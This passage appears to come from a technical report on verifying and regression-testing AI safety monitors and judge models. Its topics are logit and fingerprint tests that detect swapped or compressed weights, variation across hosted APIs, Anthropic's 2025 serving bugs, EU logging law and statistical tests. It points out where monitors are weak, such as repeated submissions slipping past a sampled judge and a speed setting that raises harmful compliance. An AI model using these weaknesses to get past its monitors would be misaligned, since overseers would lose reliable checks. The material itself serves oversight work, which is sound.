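Here v is the token the trusted copy would choose, c is the token in the record, ℓ denotes their logits, g the random numbers and T the temperature. If the tokens match, δ is zero. At temperature zero the random terms disappear, and δ is the gap between the two logits. Suppose a guard model's record contains "safe", while the trusted copy scores "unsafe" 0.03 higher. Rounding easily explains a δ of 0.03 but would not normally explain a δ of 4, though some models are noisy enough that the verifier has to measure how large δ normally gets.

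The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs on various chips and software. Karvonen and colleagues tested three models in nine configurations each, with about a million tokens per configuration. The recorded token matched the trusted copy's choice more than 98% of the time. They then measured how well the test detects faults while wrongly flagging at most 1% of honest token batches.

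| Fault | Tokens needed with the two 8-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits, or the wrong seed | 100 to 500 |
| Attention cache stored in 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | At most a few thousand |

Results were worse for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its honest runs varied so much between types of chip that the basic test could not reliably detect the small temperature change. The test could reliably detect the change when the verifier used the same type of chip and software as the provider.

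A 1% false-alarm rate is low when investigating one accusation but high for routine checks. If one batch in 1,000 is faulty and the test always detects it, routine checks produce about ten false alarms for every real fault.

The number of tokens the test needs limits its use on guard models. If a guard model writes one word per verdict, 300 tokens means 300 verdicts. The real number is probably higher, because most verdicts have wide margins and would be the same even with the wrong weights. The test could show that an operator ran a compressed model for a week, but it could not settle one disputed verdict. A judge model that writes out its reasoning may produce enough tokens in a single verdict to reveal a change as large as 4-bit compression.

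Karvonen and colleagues propose a second test, Activation-DiFR, for short outputs. The server takes the model's internal values at a token, which are thousands of numbers, and multiplies them by a fixed random matrix to get a fingerprint of perhaps eight numbers. A verifier does the same and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. Two output tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression almost perfectly, because the fingerprint shifts even when the chosen token stays the same. Detecting the 8-bit cache in the noisier Qwen model took as many as 16 to 20 tokens.

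Unlike a hash, a fingerprint shows how far apart two runs are, so it remains useful on a different chip. The operator has to save it when the monitor runs. A fingerprint can't show that a judge's sampler chose the recorded words. This weakness matters less for a classifier with a scoring head, which has no sampler. The published tests did not include any safety monitors.

### When another company hosts the monitor

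Both tests require the model's weights, so customers can't run either one if the provider keeps the weights secret. In *Randomness In Large Language Models*, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) conclude that exact reproduction is generally not possible through proprietary interfaces. They list sampling, rounding, expert routing and unannounced model updates as sources of variation. They recommend treating each output as a draw from a distribution instead of a fixed measurement.

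Providers' settings and policies do little to change this.

- **Seeds.** According to *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026), several providers, including OpenAI, offer seeds that make a repeated result likely but do not guarantee one.
- **Temperature.** Suzuki tested 14 hosted deployments in October 2026, covering seven models through two routes each. Eight rejected a temperature of zero. Google's four accepted the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignore it.
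- **Version names.** A name may not fix the number format. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) notes that hosts may serve the same open-weight model in several formats under one name, and that providers of proprietary models do not disclose the format.
- **Retirement.** *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found that providers of commercial models generally do not promise to preserve them. Peer review alone can take up much of a model's supported life, and an investigation or lawsuit can easily take longer.

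In Suzuki's experiment, the models read public documents about blood glucose meters and decided whether they met a requirement. Each deployment received 70 prompts, five times a day on two days, and every repeat was identical byte for byte. The table gives some of the first day's results.

| Model and route | Prompts with a changed label | Prompts with any change in output | Chance that two runs differ in label |
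|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 of 70 | 2 of 70 | 0% observed |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 of 70 | 31 of 70 | 3.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 8.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 13.7% |

Over both days, 12 of the 14 deployments changed at least one label. Quoted evidence changed more often than labels did. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cited different passages on 23 prompts and changed its label on about half as many. An investigator who asks a hosted judge to explain an old verdict may therefore get the same label with a different justification.

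Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same label in all five runs on a given day. But through both of Google's routes, one or two prompts got a different label on the second day, even though the model's identifier had not changed. The chance that two outputs differed in any way was 1% to 9% within a day and 18% to 52% across days. Ten reruns on the morning after an incident could therefore all agree with each other and still differ from the previous night's verdict.

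Even an open-weight model's verdicts may not repeat if the customer doesn't control the server. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie studied OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosting companies through one interface. They found that an open-weight model and a temperature of zero were not enough to make text classifications reproducible. The customer should at least use the same hosting company for every request and record its name with each verdict.

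Outsiders also struggle to check which model answered. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tried to identify the models behind hosted services from how many tokens each service counted in 30 texts. The main hypothesis failed, and the study stopped before its planned larger experiment.

A customer can prepare for this by sending the hosted monitor a fixed set of texts every day, including some near the threshold, and storing the scores. After an incident, the stored scores will show whether the service's behaviour shifted around that date, but not why, or whether the disputed call went to the same server as the daily texts. The customer can also ask the provider to sign each response together with the time, the model version and a hash of the request. A signature would prove what the service returned, but not which weights it used.

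Suzuki's results suggest that customers who need exact replay are better off hosting an open-weight model themselves. Gemma 4 31B, running on one GPU in vLLM's batch-invariant mode, returned identical bytes in all 700 calls over two days. The outputs still matched when eight senders made calls at once. Turning the mode off changed the output for 58 of the 70 prompts and the label for five. The test with eight senders took 18% longer with the mode on.

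### The faults at Anthropic in 2025

Even a provider with full access to its own servers can have trouble finding out why outputs changed. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in August and September 2025. At the time, the company was serving its Claude models on chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon.

From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to Anthropic servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, and as many as 16% after a routine change to load balancing on 29 August. From 25 August, a wrong setting on the Google chips occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English replies contained Thai or Chinese characters.

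The remaining fault involved rounding. The model calculated token probabilities in bf16, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits. Different operations could then give different results for which token was most likely, and sometimes the most likely token dropped out of consideration. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024, after noticing dropped tokens at temperature zero. They removed it in late August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes.

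The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and the outcome even depended on whether debugging tools were running. An investigator who attributed every load-dependent change to harmless rounding would have missed this bug. The size of the discrepancy distinguishes it from ordinary rounding, which swaps tokens that are nearly tied, whereas this bug could discard a token that was clearly the most probable.

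Karvonen and colleagues, who mention the incident, tested a simplified version of such a fault. For 1% of tokens, their sampler picked at random from the 2 or 32 most likely candidates, regardless of their probabilities. Token-DiFR detected both versions in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the simple average did not detect the two-candidate version, but a score that gave more weight to rare, large deviations did.

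Anthropic gives several reasons for the slow diagnosis. Its evaluations weren't sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The faults caused different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the problems. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's load-balancing change. The company rolled back the faulty code for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it hadn't reproduced the compiler bug in that model.

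A customer whose judge ran on Sonnet 4 in those weeks had much less information. Rerunning a disputed verdict in October would have used the repaired software. The public incident report, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), listed dates and models but did not identify which requests had gone wrong. On 9 September it described the routing fault as resolved, but according to the postmortem the rollout ended on 18 September. Customers therefore need to store the provider's request identifier and the platform with every verdict, so that the provider can check whether a given call reached a faulty server.

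Sometimes the cause is outside the model server. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces another decline in quality to three changes in its coding products. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to write less. The underlying service was unaffected, so replaying the model alone with the original settings would not have revealed the problem. Two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug from engineers, who needed more than a week to find and confirm it.

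### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires records of what high-risk AI systems do, but it does not require anyone to re-run them. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Many monitors fall outside these rules because they watch ordinary chatbots, which are not high-risk systems, but the rules can cover a monitor inside a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants.

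Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An operator that updates its monitor during that time could break this rule, so it should first preserve the weights, software and settings. The rule helps keep a replay possible, but the Act does not require the replay to reproduce the original verdict.

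The Act originally applied these high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and no later than August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The consolidated text gives the dates now in force. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to document and report serious incidents.

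Industry-specific rules on records can be stricter. Suzuki notes that European medical-device records must be kept for at least ten years, far longer than most hosted models remain available. US rules for electronic records in that industry require systems to perform consistently and to reveal altered records. Suzuki argues that byte-for-byte replay is a good way to meet these requirements, but says that no regulation requires it.

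### Is exact replay necessary for accountability?

Suzuki gives the best practical argument for exact replay. If outputs vary from run to run, nobody can tell from a single difference whether a change to the system caused it. After an incident, an operator that has done something wrong can use the same uncertainty to blame any mismatch on rounding, and an outsider who sees 0.49 in the log and 0.51 in the replay cannot disprove it. If serving is bit-reproducible, rounding cannot explain a mismatch, so the operator has to find the actual cause.

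The opposing argument is that accountability concerns what the system did and whether its operator acted responsibly. An authentic record shows what the system did, and the operator's tests, thresholds and response to warnings show whether the operator acted responsibly. Nobody expects a human moderator to make every borderline decision the same way twice. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* makes a similar comparison with research assistants, whose labels economists have long accepted without exact reproducibility. It adds that insisting on exactness would force researchers to give up the best models and some large projects. Chadha, Jain and Das (2026) go further and oppose bit-identical inference as a goal for language models.

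Researchers can also check one another's work without an exact match. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) proposes counting a replication as successful if its estimates fall within margins set in advance, such as two standard deviations of the reported mean. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) released enough records for others to recalculate its results, but withheld the raw prompts and responses and did not claim that anyone could replay them.

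These standards suit averages over many labels, but an incident concerns a single label. The comparison with human moderators also fails where an operator might have secretly replaced the monitor with a cheaper model, such as a compressed copy, because a person can't be replaced that way. An authentic record is enough when the investigator trusts the operator's account of its own system and needs to know what happened. When the operator is under suspicion, the investigator needs a bit-for-bit replay, so that the operator can't blame a mismatch on rounding, or at least a stored fingerprint that limits how large a mismatch rounding can explain.

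## Regression tests when the monitor itself varies

Developers regularly replace a monitor's model, reword its policy, move its threshold or upgrade its serving stack, and before each release they have to decide whether the new version is worse than the old one. In ordinary software, a regression test fails if a single output is wrong. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, found that this rule does not work for language models. They had five versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 label online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and treated each switch between versions as an update. Individual predictions went from right to wrong 10.9% of the time. In 87.9% of the cases where an update raised overall accuracy, at least one prediction still went from right to wrong.

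A rule that no label may get worse would therefore block most improvements. It could even block the old version, since an unchanged monitor can label the same input differently on two runs. Developers need a test that suits the kind of change they made.

### Identical bits, identical labels or a limit on losses

| Test | Passes if | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | Every stored number matches | Changes that should not affect the model's computation, such as new application code |
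| Identical labels | Every label matches on a set of clear cases | Changes that may shift the logits slightly, such as a library update |
| Statistical limit | The loss on cases with known answers stays below a limit set in advance | A new model, prompt or compression method |

Developers can test for identical bits by running the monitor's model in a batch-invariant mode or by leaving the model out altogether. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) record an AI agent's run, then play back some of the recorded model replies while new code handles the rest. To test the software around a monitor, developers could play back a recorded "unsafe" and check that the new code still blocks the action. Chawla and Koul tried their tool on six recorded failures with simulated model replies. The tests failed on faulty code and passed on repaired code and harmless edits, and a full playback gave the same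 bits in all 20 repetitions. But because no model runs, such a test can't show whether a new model would still answer "unsafe".

Testing a change to a numerical threshold doesn't require running the model either. Developers can apply the old and new thresholds to the same stored scores, so any difference in the labels is due to the threshold change.

A test that requires identical labels works best on a small set of attacks that the monitor must always catch. Their scores should be far from the decision threshold, or noise will cause false alarms. If each of 200 cases has a 0.1% chance of flipping between runs, about 18% of tests will fail even if the monitor hasn't changed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a similar fixed set of core tasks and past failures. Developers run it after every change of model or prompt and look for weakened refusals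 or leaked data, not for different wording.

**Statistical limit.** A new model or prompt will almost always change some labels, so developers have to decide how large a loss they will accept. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the old version twice on the same cases and count the changed labels. This measures the noise.
2. Run the new version on those cases, under the same loads, and compare it with the old one.
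3. Separate the changes by direction. On unsafe cases, a change is either a new miss or a new catch.
4. Rerun the changed cases several times with both versions.
5. Compare the loss with the limit.

### A worked example

Suppose the test set contains 2,000 unsafe cases, and the old monitor catches 1,900 of them. On a second run of the old monitor, 20 labels change, with 11 new misses and 9 new catches. The new monitor differs from the old one's first run on 30 labels, with 22 new misses and 8 new catches:

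| | New monitor: unsafe | New monitor: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Old monitor: unsafe | 1,878 | 22 |
| Old monitor: safe | 8 | 92 |

McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the 30 cases on which the versions disagree. If a case has the same probability p of being caught by either version, the chance of a new miss is p(1 − p), and so is the chance of a new catch. Noise alone should therefore split the changes like tosses of a fair coin. The probability of at least 22 misses among 30 changes is

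[C(30, 22) + C(30, 23) + … + C(30, 30)] / 2³⁰ = 8,656,937 / 1,073,741,824 ≈ 0.008

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from 30. Doubling this to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.016. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend the one-sided value, 0.008, for developers who only want to detect losses. Developers should choose between the two before they see the results.

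The totals alone would not reveal the drop in detection. Noise changed 20 labels and the new version changed 30, an increase that could easily be due to chance. A split of 15 misses and 15 catches would also total 30, with no net loss. Comparing the overall detection rates, 95.0% and 94.3%, does not help much either. A test that treats them as results from two separate samples gives p ≈ 0.33, because it ignores that both monitors judged the same cases.

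Kübler and colleagues ran compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 benchmark questions. One 8-bit version changed the score on 8.71% of questions, with no significant loss of accuracy. Another, which used 8 bits for the attention cache and the attention calculation, changed the score on 9.03%, and its accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points (p ≈ 0.00002). A limit on the number of changed scores would have treated the two versions almost identically.

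### When noise is not a fair coin

Developers often build test sets from attacks that the old monitor caught. Some of those attacks were borderline, and the old monitor caught them by luck. Because the run that selected the cases caught all of them, any other run can only add misses, even a rerun of the old monitor. The solution is to rerun the old monitor on the selected cases and compare the new monitor with that rerun.

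Load may also push labels in one direction, as it seemed to in one of Kadadekar's batching experiments. If the labels that change between two runs of the old monitor mostly change in the same direction, the p-value for the new one is unreliable. Running both versions under the same mix of loads reduces this risk.

### Rerunning the changed cases

Reruns show which changes are stable. Suppose the developers run each of the 30 changed cases ten more times with both versions. In 13 of the 22 new misses, the old monitor catches the attack every time and the new one never does. Only one of the eight new catches is equally stable. The other 16 cases vary between runs of at least one version, so they are probably mostly noise. Somebody should read the 13 stable misses.

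The developers have to rerun the catches as well as the misses. If they rerun only the misses and cross off those that the new monitor catches, it will never look worse than the old one, even if it misses cases that the old one caught.

Changes that persist across repeated runs can be common after a model update. Ma and colleagues repeated each prediction 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. In 63.8% of the regressions they found, the model gave the same answer every time. Rounding near a threshold can't explain such consistent errors. The models tested are now several years old, so the percentage may not apply to current monitors.

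To save money on tests, Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions whose scores never change when the original model answers them ten times with some randomness. On one large benchmark, this removed almost half of the questions but kept 89% of the score changes caused by the 8-bit attention cache. The method makes sense for testing a change in compression or serving, but with a new model it could remove the confident verdicts that Ma and colleagues saw go wrong.

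### Deciding how much loss to accept

The new monitor in the example catches 14 fewer attacks, a loss of 0.7 percentage points. With b new misses, c new catches and n cases, the standard error of the loss is approximately

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(30 − 196/2,000) / 2,000 ≈ 0.27 percentage points

This gives a 90% confidence interval of about 0.25 to 1.15 points. If the developers had set a limit of 1 point, the new monitor would fail, because the true loss could exceed 1 point. With a limit of 3 points it would pass, despite the p-value of 0.016.

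*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) used a 3-point limit to test whether faster serving made models more likely to answer harmful requests. Rerunning the original models had changed the rate of harmful answers by as much as 2.75 points, so a much tighter limit would have been hard to apply. For the monitor in the example, a 3-point rise in the miss rate would add 60 misses to the existing 100, which most operators would consider too many.

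A high p-value does not show that a new monitor is as good as the old one, because a small test can easily miss a loss. Kübler and colleagues give an approximate formula for the chance that a one-sided test at the 5% level will detect a loss:

power ≈ Φ(δ × √(n/f) − 1.645)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, δ is the true loss and f is the share of labels that change. With n = 2,000 and f = 1.5%, the test would detect a loss of 0.7 points about 82% of the time, but a loss of 0.3 points only 29% of the time. Detecting the smaller loss 80% of the time would take about 10,300 cases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) estimates that its own comparisons, with 400 pairs each, needed 40 to 50 changed results for 80% power. Fewer are enough if nearly all go the same way, and six changes, all in one direction, give a two-sided p-value of 0.03.

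The developers also need a separate set of safe cases. A monitor that blocked everything would catch all 2,000 attacks.

Finally, an acceptable average can hide a serious loss on one type of case. In the study by Ma and colleagues, 90% of the regressions on discussions from the software site GitHub involved toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) recommend testing groups of related cases, because a single failure is weak evidence about the system and an overall score doesn't show which behaviour changed. Their tool finds such groups automatically, but they tested it on software repair, not on monitors. A monitor's developers could group cases by hazard category or language. With 20 groups and a 5% significance level, they should expect about one false alarm each time they test all the groups, so they need to adjust the p-values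 for the number of groups.

### Rewording the policy

Even a purely cosmetic edit to an LLM judge's prompt needs a regression test. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had judges decide whether agents had followed a written safety policy. They then reworded the policy and subtracted the flip rate of identical reruns from the flip rate between the two wordings:

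excess flip rate = flips after rewording − flips on identical reruns

Some of the new wordings, which three annotators had confirmed kept the meaning, still changed up to 9.1% of verdicts above the noise. For three of the four small judges, the most disruptive edit only moved the policy's exceptions to the front. These edits did not change the verdicts of a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, above the noise.

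When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe". The judges responded to the policy's content, so the direction of the changes can help developers distinguish a real shift in strictness from sensitivity to wording. The excess flip rate can't show this difference because it combines changes in both directions.

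### Testing the version that will run in production

A team may test its monitor in a deterministic mode and then serve it with faster kernels, a prefix cache and compressed weights. The test results will be identical on every run, but they come from a version of the monitor that users will never encounter.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured the effects of a setting chosen for speed in mixture-of-experts models. In vLLM, changing one line of the configuration makes such a model send each token to fewer experts. Using about two-thirds of the usual number made decoding 15% to 28% faster at a batch size of 8 and lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than two points.

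The researchers then sent 472 harmful requests with an added instruction not to refuse. The faster setting raised the share that Qwen1.5-MoE answered harmfully from 46.6% to 65.0%. It turned 101 safe responses harmful and, judging by the net change, about 14 harmful ones safe. Two runs of the original model had differed on only 20 responses, with 9 changes one way and 11 the other.

The researchers tested monitored models rather than monitors, and the increase was significant in only three of the nine. One unaffected model, GPT-OSS-20B, belongs to the family behind gpt-oss-safeguard. The researchers also chose their 3-point limit after seeing results from the first two models, although an 18-point rise would exceed any reasonable limit. The results show that developers can't infer safety behaviour from a general accuracy test, or from a test with the faster setting turned off.

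The inference engine can also affect accuracy. When Kübler and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B in vLLM, its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 17.7%. The drop was much smaller in a spot check with another engine, which suggests a bug in vLLM.

A deterministic mode is still useful for finding out why a label changed, because developers can undo one edit at a time and see its effect without noise. But to decide whether to release, they should test the stack that will run in production, as Kadadekar also advises.

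### Library updates that change every bit

Cankaya found that a library update can change the arithmetic, so a test for identical bits can fail when nothing is wrong. When Kübler and colleagues reran the original Llama 3.1 8B, the score changed on 1.31% of questions. Switching to another engine, another chip or a single GPU changed it on 2.4% to 2.8%. None of these changes reduced accuracy significantly.

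If the test fails after every update, developers may get used to replacing the stored reference values without looking into the cause. A real fault that arrives with an update would then become part of the new reference.

It is safer to treat a bit mismatch as a reason to run the other tests. Developers first check that the logits have shifted by about as much as they do when the load changes. They then compare labels on the clear cases, and run the statistical test if any labels differ or the shifts are unusually large. They should save new reference values only after the update passes.

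### Does a deterministic test hide rare failures?

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that deterministic tests make models look safer than they are. Greedy decoding shows only one of a model's possible outputs. Suppose harmful outputs have a combined probability of 1% for a certain prompt. If the greedy output is safe, the test will report no risk however often the developers repeat it. Yet the chance of at least one harmful output in 16 random samples is

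1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%

Joshi and colleagues also report large gaps between greedy and sampled tests. One model's rate of harmful answers rises from 6% with greedy decoding to 32% when one harmful answer among eight samples is enough to count. The caption of the table containing these figures refers to simulations, so they are weak evidence about real models, but the argument depends only on the arithmetic above.

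If a judge that samples its reasoning passes a certain attack 1% of the time, an attacker who submits it 16 times has about a 15% chance of getting it through. A regression test that uses greedy decoding would not reveal this risk.

But greedy decoding and deterministic arithmetic are separate choices. Developers can fix the arithmetic and still vary the seeds. With 300 different seeds, they would have a 95% chance of seeing the 1% failure at least once, and they could replay it exactly from its seed. Joshi and colleagues also distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical noise, and accept that deterministic modes are indispensable for regression testing. They object to making those modes the normal way to run and evaluate models.

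Numerical noise would also be a poor way to look for rare failures. Batching rarely shifts the logits enough to reverse a 99% to 1% preference, so a greedy monitor on a busy server would almost always give the same verdict in such a case. Removing the noise would therefore hide very few of these failures.

Varying the seed does not help if the monitor uses greedy decoding in production, because the seed then has no effect. An attacker who resubmits the same text will normally get the same verdict, but one who finds a wording that passes can use it repeatedly. Developers of such monitors should instead vary the input with paraphrases, translations and different formatting.

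When a test uses many seeds, each case has a detection rate instead of a single label. The old and new versions may produce dissimilar outputs from the same seed because their probabilities differ. Developers should therefore compare the two versions' average rates for each case. Kübler and colleagues provide a version of their paired test for such scores.

### Repeatable but wrong

A consistent monitor can still be wrong, so a regression test also needs to check whether verdicts are correct. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) studied 21 LLM judges that compared pairs of answers. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, scoring 0.992 for agreement between its own runs, where 1 is perfect. But it also had the strongest position bias, meaning a preference for an answer because of its position. With the answers shown in both orders, an unbiased judge would choose each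 position half the time. Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time, a bias of 19.2 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a consistency of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points.

Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs at temperature zero with caching turned off, along with a test that swaps the order of the answers. A monitor that reads one transcript has no answers to swap, so its developers could instead change details that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the policy's clauses.

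Ordinary code can check the facts behind some verdicts. *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) tested AI agents in a simulated emergency department, where an LLM judge decided whether they had met criteria such as ordering a particular treatment. For 44 of these criteria, Dent then wrote rules that checked the system's log for the required action. The rules agreed with the judge on 76.1% of 264 verdicts. Dent attributed 46 of the 63 disagreements to hallucinations, in which the judge passed an agent although the log contained no successful matching action. A more repeatable judge could have made the same mistakes on every run.

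The rules were repeatable too, but some of them were wrong. An early version counted a malformed order as a genuine attempt to treat the patient. In other cases, the judge correctly recognised an attempt that had failed only because of a fault in the simulator. Only 10 of the 44 rules agreed with the judge in all six trials, and Dent cleared those to replace it. On these data, the change would make grading more repeatable but would not correct any verdicts. Another 26 rules need review by doctors because software, rather than a clinician, had classified the disagreements.

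Without known answers, the direction of change is weak evidence of whether a monitor has improved. In the same project, Dent repaired the grading software and regraded saved runs, which changed 602 verdicts from pass to fail and only 9 from fail to pass. A paired test would have found an overwhelming difference but not its cause, which was that the software had begun to enforce conditions it had previously dropped. Developers who see such a split on unlabelled traffic have to read a sample of the changed cases to find out which version of the monitor is right.
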